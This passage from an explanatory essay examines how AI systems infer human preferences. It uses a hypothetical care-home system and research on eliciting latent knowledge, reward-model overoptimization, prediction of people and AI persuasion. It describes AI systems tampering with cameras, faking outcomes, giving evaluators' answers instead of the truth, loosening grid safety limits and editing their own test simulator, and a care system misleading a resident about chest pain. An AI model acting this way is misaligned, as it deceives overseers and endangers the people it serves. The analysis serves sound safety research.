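On a third reading, the gaps persist but do little to limit the system's power. Natural selection has produced working eyes without understanding them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited KataGo's weaknesses before they did, even though enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. The attackers also had advantages that people might not have against a superintelligence. They could practise on a copy that never changed, and they could lose without consequence. A superintelligence that learned from its first defeat, or prevented its opponents from trying again, would be much harder to exploit. But it might face opponents with AI systems of their own, which could search for its weaknesses far faster than people could.

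The second and third readings are compatible, and together they fit the Go evidence best. If both are right, the gaps would be a poor safeguard for anyone hoping to resist a superintelligence, but would still be dangerous to the people it manages.

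## The difference between predicting reactions and knowing preferences

Even if the care home's system could predict exactly what every resident would say and do in any situation, it could be wrong about what they wanted, partly because "what people want" has at least five meanings.

### Five meanings of "what people want"

Mr Pell, another of the residents, gets a pain in his chest whenever he climbs the stairs, and he asks the system whether he should worry. The system tells him that it is probably indigestion. What he wants could then mean any of these:

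- **Immediate reaction:** how he responds at that moment. He is relieved, and his carer notes a cheerful evening.
- **Observed choice:** what he picks from the options in front of him. When the doctor visits on Thursday, he plays cards instead.
- **Stated preference:** what he says he wants. He tells his carer that he would rather not trouble the doctor.
- **Informed preference:** what he would want if he knew the relevant facts. He has a narrowed artery, and if he knew that, he would want treatment.
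- **Welfare:** what is good for him. Treatment would probably give him several more years of a life he enjoys.

All five usually agree. A resident who feels cold asks for a blanket, takes it, is glad of it and is better off with it, and nothing she could learn would change her mind. In Mr Pell's case they don't all agree. A system with a perfect model of his immediate reactions would predict that "indigestion" would cheer him up and that any mention of his heart would frighten him. If it measured what he wanted by his reactions, its accuracy would only make it better at keeping him away from the doctor.

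Informed preference and welfare can also differ. Mr Pell smokes, and he would continue even if he knew everything smoking does to him. Some philosophers think a person's welfare consists in getting what he would want if he were informed, in which case smoking may be good for Mr Pell. Others think it consists in pleasure, health or other goods, regardless of what he would want. Predictions about Mr Pell could not settle which view is right.

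### Why behaviour does not reveal what someone wants

A system can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone, even if it can already predict everything they will do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They then divide the person into two parts. A reward function, $R$, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner, $p$, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The behaviour, $\pi$, is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so

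$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce $\pi$ regardless. The observer therefore can't work out $R$ from $\pi$ alone, just as you can't work out two numbers if you know only that they multiply to twelve.

Take a woman who says that she is on a diet. Every afternoon she can have cake or fruit, and every afternoon she eats the cake. At least four accounts of her fit:

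| Account | Score for cake | Score for fruit | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest score | More cake |
| Self-defeating dieter | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest score | Somebody else choosing for her |
| Person with no goals | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the scores | Nothing |
| Weak-willed dieter | −1 | 1 | Picks the highest score unless she can see cake | Keeping the cake out of sight |

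Her talk about her diet is also behaviour that each account can explain, though most people would take it as a sign that she is weak-willed. She might love cake and enjoy the sympathy that dieters get, or she might have no goals and just follow a longer routine. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since each account can include a planner that produces whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling all her scores would not change what she should choose, and an observer who knew that she was perfectly rational could resolve most of the remaining ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments.

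The system can't avoid losses by playing safe. If it always brings cake and she wants fruit, it falls two points a day short of the best it could do. If it alternates, it falls short by an average of one point a day, whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the system does, some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

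### Why the simplest account need not be right

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, a person who pursues a goal well and a person who pursues the opposite goal perfectly badly are about equally simple. If $-p$ is the planner that reverses every score before acting on it, then

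$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

Adding two minus signs to a program hardly lengthens it, so an observer can't reliably work out whether someone wants a thing or its opposite by favouring the simpler program.

The account without goals will also always be among the shortest. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function can generate the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Adding one line to that shortest program turns it into a crude account in which she has no goals and just behaves as she does. Another crude account, in which her only goal is to do exactly what she does, is always about as short.

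A realistic account, however, has to specify which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the strength of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account would be longer than the crude ones, though they call this a conjecture.

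The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the realistic account of the dieter is not the shortest. Her wants and weaknesses presumably produce her behaviour, so the shortest program for that behaviour may work by modelling them. The realistic account would then be the shortest, and the crude ones would be slightly longer because they would contain it. This objection assumes that a brain divides neatly into wants and reasoning, which is doubtful. Even if it does, the account with the signs reversed would be nearly as short, and the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter.

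### What an observer can add

People can work out what others want, at least some of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what their paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, we might assume that people choose what they want more often than its opposite, which rules out a dieter who consistently acts against her own preferences. We might also assume that what a dieter says when she is calm is better evidence of what she wants than what she does in front of a cake. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but an observer who starts with them can learn a great deal from behaviour.

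Economists who infer preferences from purchases make the stronger assumption that people choose rationally, which implies that the dieter wants cake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this assumption is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably know the usual assumptions better than any person. It could predict that most readers would call the dieter weak-willed, and for everyday purposes that may be enough. But it would be predicting what people say about her, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

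Knowledge of human psychology narrows the possible explanations further. Knowing how strongly people respond to food they can see, for example, gives good reason to prefer the weak-willed account. Psychology may also help with wants that people never act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by de Font-Reaulx, points out that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so an AI system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that human values have a generative structure. If many particular wants grow out of a few basic concerns, a system that knew how much Mrs Dunne loved her daughter might have guessed that she would miss the window. Still, psychology describes both the dieter's craving and her plan to lose weight, and someone has to decide which of them counts as what she wants.

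An observer might also look at how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, so the better hand will take the money. She may want the money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big and believe, from his confidence, that he has the two cards.

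Her goals in the two cases are opposites, but her action is the same. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which goal she had by reading the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. If Alice were human, we would need to look at her brain and know which activity represented her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even with a program, this method works only if the parts mean what their labels suggest.

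### What someone would want if they knew more

The best way to find out what Mr Hale would want if he knew about the visiting nurse is to tell him. But a system often has to decide for people it can't tell, because there are too many of them, they are unconscious, or it is too late. It then has to work out what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, and good predictions of their reactions may not be enough.

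Suppose a large trial finds that 60 per cent of residents who hear about the nurse ask to go home, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. Out of every hundred residents who hear nothing, seventy never ask, and the trial doesn't show how many of them would have asked if they had known about her. If the thirty who ask anyway would also have asked after hearing about her, the number is thirty, or 43 per cent of the seventy. But perhaps those thirty imagine living alone as they used to, and would drop the idea once they learned how much care they needed. The number could then be as high as sixty, or 86 per cent. A system could predict the percentage in both groups perfectly and still not know the true number. This is an instance of Nayebi's result that exact knowledge of the effects of actions doesn't generally settle counterfactual questions.

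Giving someone information can also push them towards a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. The purchases fit a rational customer who has acquired a new want, but they also fit a customer whose old want the advert has overridden. To learn Mr Hale's informed preference, the system would have to know which ways of telling him about the nurse would inform him and which would sway him, and it couldn't learn this from his reaction.

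The idea of an informed preference becomes less clear as the options get further from anything the person could understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to carrying out the wishes of ants. In one scenario, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants what they want and instead works out what they would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that it means anything to ask what ants would want if they understood that much. The same question does have a meaning for Mr Hale, because he can understand what a visiting nurse does. But a superintelligence might have other options that nobody could explain to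 him, and for those his position would be closer to that of the ants.

### Wants about things as people conceive them

A system that knew which of a person's impulses counted as wants would still have to work out what those wants were about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people want things to be true of the world as they conceive it, with its trees, cars and other people, and don't just want to believe that they are true. Mrs Dunne wants her daughter to be on the bus, and a convincing fake video wouldn't satisfy that want even if she never found out it was fake.

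Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. He doesn't notice it in the pictures, so he ranks that world equal to a similar one without a genocide. If he does notice mass graves, probably in a picture of a news broadcast, he ranks that world low. The system may conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

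Even a perfectly rational person's choices would leave out some of what she values. Suppose that her values divide into those about things she can affect, $x$, and those about things she can't, $y$:

$$u(x, y) = u_1(x) + u_2(y).$$

Her actions change only $x$, so she would choose the same way whatever $u_2$ was. She may care a great deal about the happiness of people she will never meet, and no record of her choices would show it. (She might mention it if somebody asked, which is one reason to ask.)

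Some preferences are about things that may not exist, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. In the care home, a widow might set a place at supper for her late husband because she believes his ghost comes to eat with her. If there are no ghosts, the system would make wrong predictions by planning with her model of the world, but its own model contains nobody for her to welcome. It could instead try to predict what she would want if she stopped believing in ghosts, but that is again a guess about a counterfactual, since some widows would put the plate away and others would keep setting it out in his memory.

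Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because it may be unclear what in the real world, if anything, a want points at. The problem also arises when the company asks for residents to be "content", a state that it could not define and has never measured.

### What is true and what a person would believe

Suppose the system does know that Mrs Dunne misses her window. The company could ask it, but the answer might not be true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many plans, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some plans produce good pictures by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. A system that correctly predicts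 those pictures seems to know that the diamond is gone, although the pictures don't show it.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the designers add a part called a reporter, which answers questions about what is going on. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A **direct translator** converts what the system's own model contains into human terms, and so reports what a person should believe.
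- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the pictures, and reports that.

If people are right about all the training cases, both reporters give the same answers, so training doesn't favour either one. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes. In the care home, a direct translator would report that Mrs Dunne misses the window, while a human simulator would report that she is happy in her new room, because an inspector who read the carers' notes would think so.

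Better training data may not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider two ways to get more correctly labelled cases: having people tamper with the vault and label what they did, and giving people AI assistants that help them understand more. But a reporter that simulated a better-informed person would also match those labels, and would still miss tampering that relied on something no person had understood. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals from outside researchers, describes rewarding reporters whose answers depend closely on the system's internal state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the pictures.

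*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems. It calls a system honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. The systems it studies are ideally capable, meaning they do as well as possible on their objective under any change in conditions. If the evaluator who scores the answers makes mistakes that such a system can learn to predict, training for high scores always produces a system that gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour one equally capable system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

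The second result doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside a system as well as judging its answers. But the risk seems especially serious for questions about what people want, because often nobody can check the answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The question of whether Mrs Dunne is content is harder even to state precisely.

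### Whether a deeper model makes human concepts easier to find

A direct translator needs the system's model to contain something that corresponds to human concepts. There are good reasons to expect a deeper model to contain many such counterparts. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a real pattern, since you can learn about other trees by examining one, and that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise that pattern. People also act on their concepts, so a system that predicts people well has to represent what they mean by "content" or "home".

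Even when a model uses unfamiliar concepts, translating them into ours may be simple. This was true of the Othello network, which sorted discs by player instead of by colour. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of a system that records what is at every point in space but has no entry for "inside the vault". A short program could check which points lie inside the vault and look for the diamond there.

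They worry about a worse case, in which the model that predicts best has dropped the familiar concepts altogether. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later statement of the problem, lists severe mismatches of this kind among the features that make it especially hard. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about something with no counterpart in the system's model.

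A deeper model could therefore make the system better at predicting how people use the word "content", including how they would answer questions about imaginary cases. A human simulator needs the same ability. Applying the word correctly to facts that people can't see is a different task, and it may get harder as the system's own description of a resident moves further from any description that her family would recognise. The translation from that description into human terms would become longer, while a simulation of the inspector could stay the same length. If training favours simple reporters, it would then tend to favour the one that gives the inspector's opinion.

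## How well AI systems predict people

In the examples so far, we assumed that the care home's system could predict people as well as each example required. Real systems predict volunteers in experiments fairly well, but they predict particular people much less well. On some simple questions about what a person will do, they have scored worse than a coin toss.

### Choices in psychology experiments

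*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Binz, Akata and colleagues, describes one of the broadest attempts to predict human behaviour. The team built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on written records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, a volunteer repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points she wins or loses. Centaur is given the instructions and everything she has done so far, and it outputs a probability for each possible next choice.

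Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the volunteers for testing and scored each model by

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice a volunteer actually made at step $t$. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. The specialised models that psychologists have built for particular experiments scored 0.56. The table converts these scores, and those from three harder tests, into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the actual choice.

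| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New volunteers, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its lead in those experiments was modest, but the second and third rows show that it also did better when the researchers changed the experiment.

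Critics say that a model can fit behaviour this well without modelling the mind that produced it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit data that no human produced. But Binz and colleagues have some evidence that Centaur learned something specific to people. In economic games, it correctly predicted human players 64 per cent of the time and an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. Human volunteers had also found people easier to predict than the artificial player.

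But Centaur can also recall lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven, according to University of Edinburgh lecture slides summarising a critique by Bowers and colleagues. It had matched people's answers better than a specialised model did on the lists that Binz and colleagues used. It seems to have learned how volunteers respond to such lists without learning the memory limit that causes those responses.

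Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. On the four tasks where it did best, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, although it did better with the real instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice. The false order is weak evidence for this, because the record showed volunteers pressing other keys, so a good predictor would have ignored the order too. Stronger evidence comes from a third test, in which Liu and Ding removed everything except the key presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks, so some of its success doesn't depend on information about what the volunteers were trying to do.

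A model can also predict each next choice well but behave nothing like a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose one slot machine pays better for the first fifty rounds and the other for the next fifty, and a volunteer changes machines once, in round 55. If a program always predicts that she will repeat her last choice, it will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never change machines when it plays the game itself.

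Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this fault in Centaur. When it played such a game alone, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it stuck with the first machine to the end. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game, so the result may depend on which feature of the play is measured. Namazova and colleagues tried only three tasks, and for the first they tested Centaur's predictions on choices from a simple learning model, not from people. A later paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), is more favourable. It reports that theories of choice developed by AI agents from Centaur's simulated volunteers can carry over to humans, based on tests against ten experiments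 with real volunteers.

Much of this criticism is irrelevant to someone who only wants forecasts, but it matters to a manager who wants to know what residents will do over the next year under a new rule. This is because the system then has to generate a long sequence of behaviour without a real person correcting it at every step.

### Simulations of particular people

Centaur's training data contain little about the volunteers themselves, such as their age or personality. Other researchers try to simulate specific individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as each person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about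 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves, is the first figure divided by the second.

The figure is less impressive given that a baseline model given only a few facts about each person, such as age, race and politics, scored 71 per cent on the same scale. A system can score highly mostly by predicting what people in general say. If 32 of the care home's forty residents prefer tea to coffee, a system that predicts tea for everyone will be right 80 per cent of the time, but it won't identify any of the coffee drinkers.

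A correlation between predicted and actual answers avoids this problem because it measures whether the system can tell people apart. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used it in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built simulations, or digital twins, of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes the average correlation was about 0.2, so a twin's answers accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answer. The twins also varied less than the people did and were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views.

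The two studies used different questions and methods, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that these systems are good at predicting what people like Mrs Dunne tend to say, but much worse at predicting how she differs from them, as in her fondness for a noisy room.

### Reasoning about what people believe

To predict someone's behaviour, a system often has to keep track of what that person doesn't know. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. A child who answers "in the drawer" has confused what Maxi knows with what the child knows.

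Language models now often pass such tests, but *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that this shows little, since the stories and their answers are widely available online. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), even leading models remain well below human level on harder versions with more characters and longer chains of events. In that study, scores improved substantially when a separate program kept track of what had happened in the story. So some of the failures probably came from losing track of events, not from confusion about beliefs.

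*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each model answers three questions with two options each: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including later ones that the researchers added in a revision.

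| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the lowest scores show a consistent mistake. The models know about the mould and answer as if Mary did too, even though they have just said that she doesn't. Thinking at length doesn't reliably prevent this. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away because offering to help would risk a bite. (Someone might call Mary's purchase unreasonable just because it turned out badly, which could explain some of the third column. It can't explain the second.)

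Gu and colleagues also reminded each model of its own answer about what the person knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then predicted behaviour correctly 96.9 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 84.1 per cent of the time. The model could use the correct information it had, but usually didn't without a reminder. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging behaviour rose only to 42.2 per cent.

It is unclear how the leading models of 2026 would do. The most recent follow-up, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), tested three small open models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly identified what the person believed 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Showing it a solved question about a similar story raised that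 accuracy to 66.0 per cent, but reduced its correct judgements of the behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Gu and colleagues had found a smaller gap for the same model, 88.1 per cent for beliefs and 38.5 per cent for behaviour, so the numbers depend on how researchers run the test.

A system with this fault could easily misread Mr Hale. If it forgot that he had never heard of the visiting nurse, it would take his silence about her to mean that he preferred to stay.

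### Persuading people

AI systems are better at changing what people say than these results might suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader who argued for it. The persuader was either a human or one of several AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell people which. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The table shows the effect of each kind of human persuader relative to this group, in points, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

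| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

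This doesn't show that the AI systems understood their listeners better. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI systems replied in under a second with almost 300. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

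Even the slowed-down systems did as well as some of the world's best debaters, which required answering objections and choosing relevant facts. They needed a good reaction model for this but not a preference model, because the researchers had fixed each policy in advance and a persuader scored by moving people towards it, whether or not it served anything they wanted. Successful persuasion shows only the understanding it required. The system had to know about Mr Hale's wish in order to steer him away from his house, but it might need only a large supply of facts about buses to persuade him to support a policy on bus lanes.

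A better test would be whether a persuader could predict which of the changes people would stand by after hearing the other side. Nobody has run this test, but Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, the shift from AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from human persuasion was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Most of the AI systems' effect was therefore temporary, although people may have forgotten the arguments rather than rejected them.

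### Limits on any predictor of people

A superintelligence would presumably predict people better than the systems in these studies, but some writers think people are unpredictable in ways no intelligence could overcome. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that societies and markets are computationally irreducible, meaning roughly that there is no shortcut to calculating what they will do, and that a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would therefore face the same uncertainty as human planners.

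Chaos is a related problem, and easier to put in numbers. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements keeps doubling. If it starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, it reaches a size $\Delta$ that makes the forecast useless after

$$t^* = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}\right)$$

days. With a doubling time of five days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only fifty days, and a million times more precisely by a hundred. More intelligence can't change this relationship, so if human affairs are chaotic, a superintelligence could not say in March who will quarrel at supper in June.

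A superintelligence may not need detailed long-range forecasts. Chaos rules those out, but we can still know that winter will be colder than summer, or that residents quarrel more when the home is short of staff. A system that acts can also correct its course, as a driver does in a gusty wind. The review gives no evidence on how quickly errors grow in social life, and the answer surely differs between a stock market and a breakfast room. The review is more convincing when it argues that markets and institutions react to whoever tries to steer them, so a superintelligence would be up against others who were trying to predict it.

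The second limit is that people may not have a preference until they have to choose. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued that we often construct preferences on the spot, and that the wording of the question and the options on offer affect the result. This may be one reason Park's volunteers answered about a fifth of the questions differently two weeks later. A superintelligence could learn how wording and mood affect people's answers, and so predict those answers better than anyone does now. But suppose Mr Hale would say yes if the system asked whether he would like to go home with a nurse's help, and no if it asked whether he wanted to leave his friends. The system would then determine his answer by choosing which question to ask, and it could predict both answers perfectly without having found out what he wants.

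Lack of data is the limit that a superintelligence could do most about. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks, AI companies have plenty of commentary but few records of anyone doing the task, as if they were training a chess program on articles about chess. He thinks simulation can't fill the gap because the information about what people want doesn't exist until millions of them make choices in a market. He compares a superintelligence built entirely inside a data centre to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where a strategy he has spent weeks planning becomes worthless about five minutes into a twelve-hour game.

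Reed's argument goes too far if it means that nobody can predict a choice before people make it. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did in experiments unlike those it had learned from. Reed is more convincing when he says that a system can't determine how good such predictions are without checking them against real people. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, but says it will have to come from using AI systems throughout the economy and learning from what happens.

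A system that already runs a care home, with a speaker beside every bed, has many chances to learn, but it will mostly collect records of how people react to what it chooses to tell them. Mr Pell had a cheerful evening after the system told him that his chest pain was indigestion. A thousand records of evenings like that would not show what he would have done if it had said the pain might be coming from his heart.

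## What happens when a system acts on a shallow model of people

Even if the care home's system pursues whatever it infers the residents want, its model of them still contains errors, like its mistake about Mrs Dunne's room. The harm these errors do depends partly on how many options the system compares before it acts, because the option that looks best is often one it has overrated.

### Picking the best of a thousand plans

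Suppose the system compares 1,000 plans for the coming month and picks the one with the highest estimated value to the residents. Let $V$ be a plan's true value, $X$ the system's error and $U = V + X$ its estimate. Assume $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the errors are as large as the real differences between plans.

The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the winning plan has an estimate of about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.6$. To find out how much of this is real, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which for averages of zero becomes

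$$E[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The two variances are equal, so the plan is worth half its estimate, about 2.3, and the other half is error. The errors roughly cancel out across all 1,000 plans, but the top-ranked plan is usually both good and overrated, because either one can raise a plan to the top of the list.

The residents still gain, because a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. Even a perfect model would find one worth only 3.2. If the system compared a million plans, it would pick one worth about 3.4 but estimate its value at 6.9. With errors of this kind, more search always helps, though by less than estimated.

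Errors about people may be less evenly spread, because a model can be roughly right about most plans and wildly wrong about a few. For example, a plan that kept the residents heavily sedated would produce long nights of sleep, calm mood notes and no complaints. Suppose a mistake like this adds 10 to the estimate for one plan in 200. The table compares the two cases.

| Plans compared | Winner's estimate, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, with rare large errors |
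|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Among 1,000 plans, about five contain the large mistake, and the system nearly always picks one of them. That plan's estimated value is about 11.5 and its true value is 0.8, so the residents would have done better if the system had considered only ten plans.

The large mistakes in this example are all the same size, so a long enough search would start to pick out the better plans among those with large mistakes. When errors have a heavy tail, extreme errors are common enough that further search keeps finding larger ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, options with extremely high estimates are worth no more on average than options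 picked at random. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, average true value keeps rising as the estimates rise.

In these models the worst result is that the search achieves nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a very capable system does much worse than one that acts at random. A random plan for an electricity grid would probably change little, because serious damage takes skill. But a skilled system rewarded for reducing power cuts might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. The designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but they could not list every such possibility in advance.

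Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, or helps only within fixed groups of similar outcomes. It also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the system learns about its environment, so the system can't use what it learns about people to correct the objective. Together, these assumptions nearly amount to assuming that the system's model of what people want is shallow. The theorem gives a reason to fear shallow models in capable systems, but it doesn't show that every capable system would have one.

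### Experiments with learned reward models

Companies often train language models to score well on a reward model, a program trained on people's comparisons of answers. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when this optimization goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They had a language model write many answers to each question, up to 60,000 in one test, and kept the answer that a smaller reward model scored highest. In other tests they used reinforcement learning instead.

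With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For picking the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

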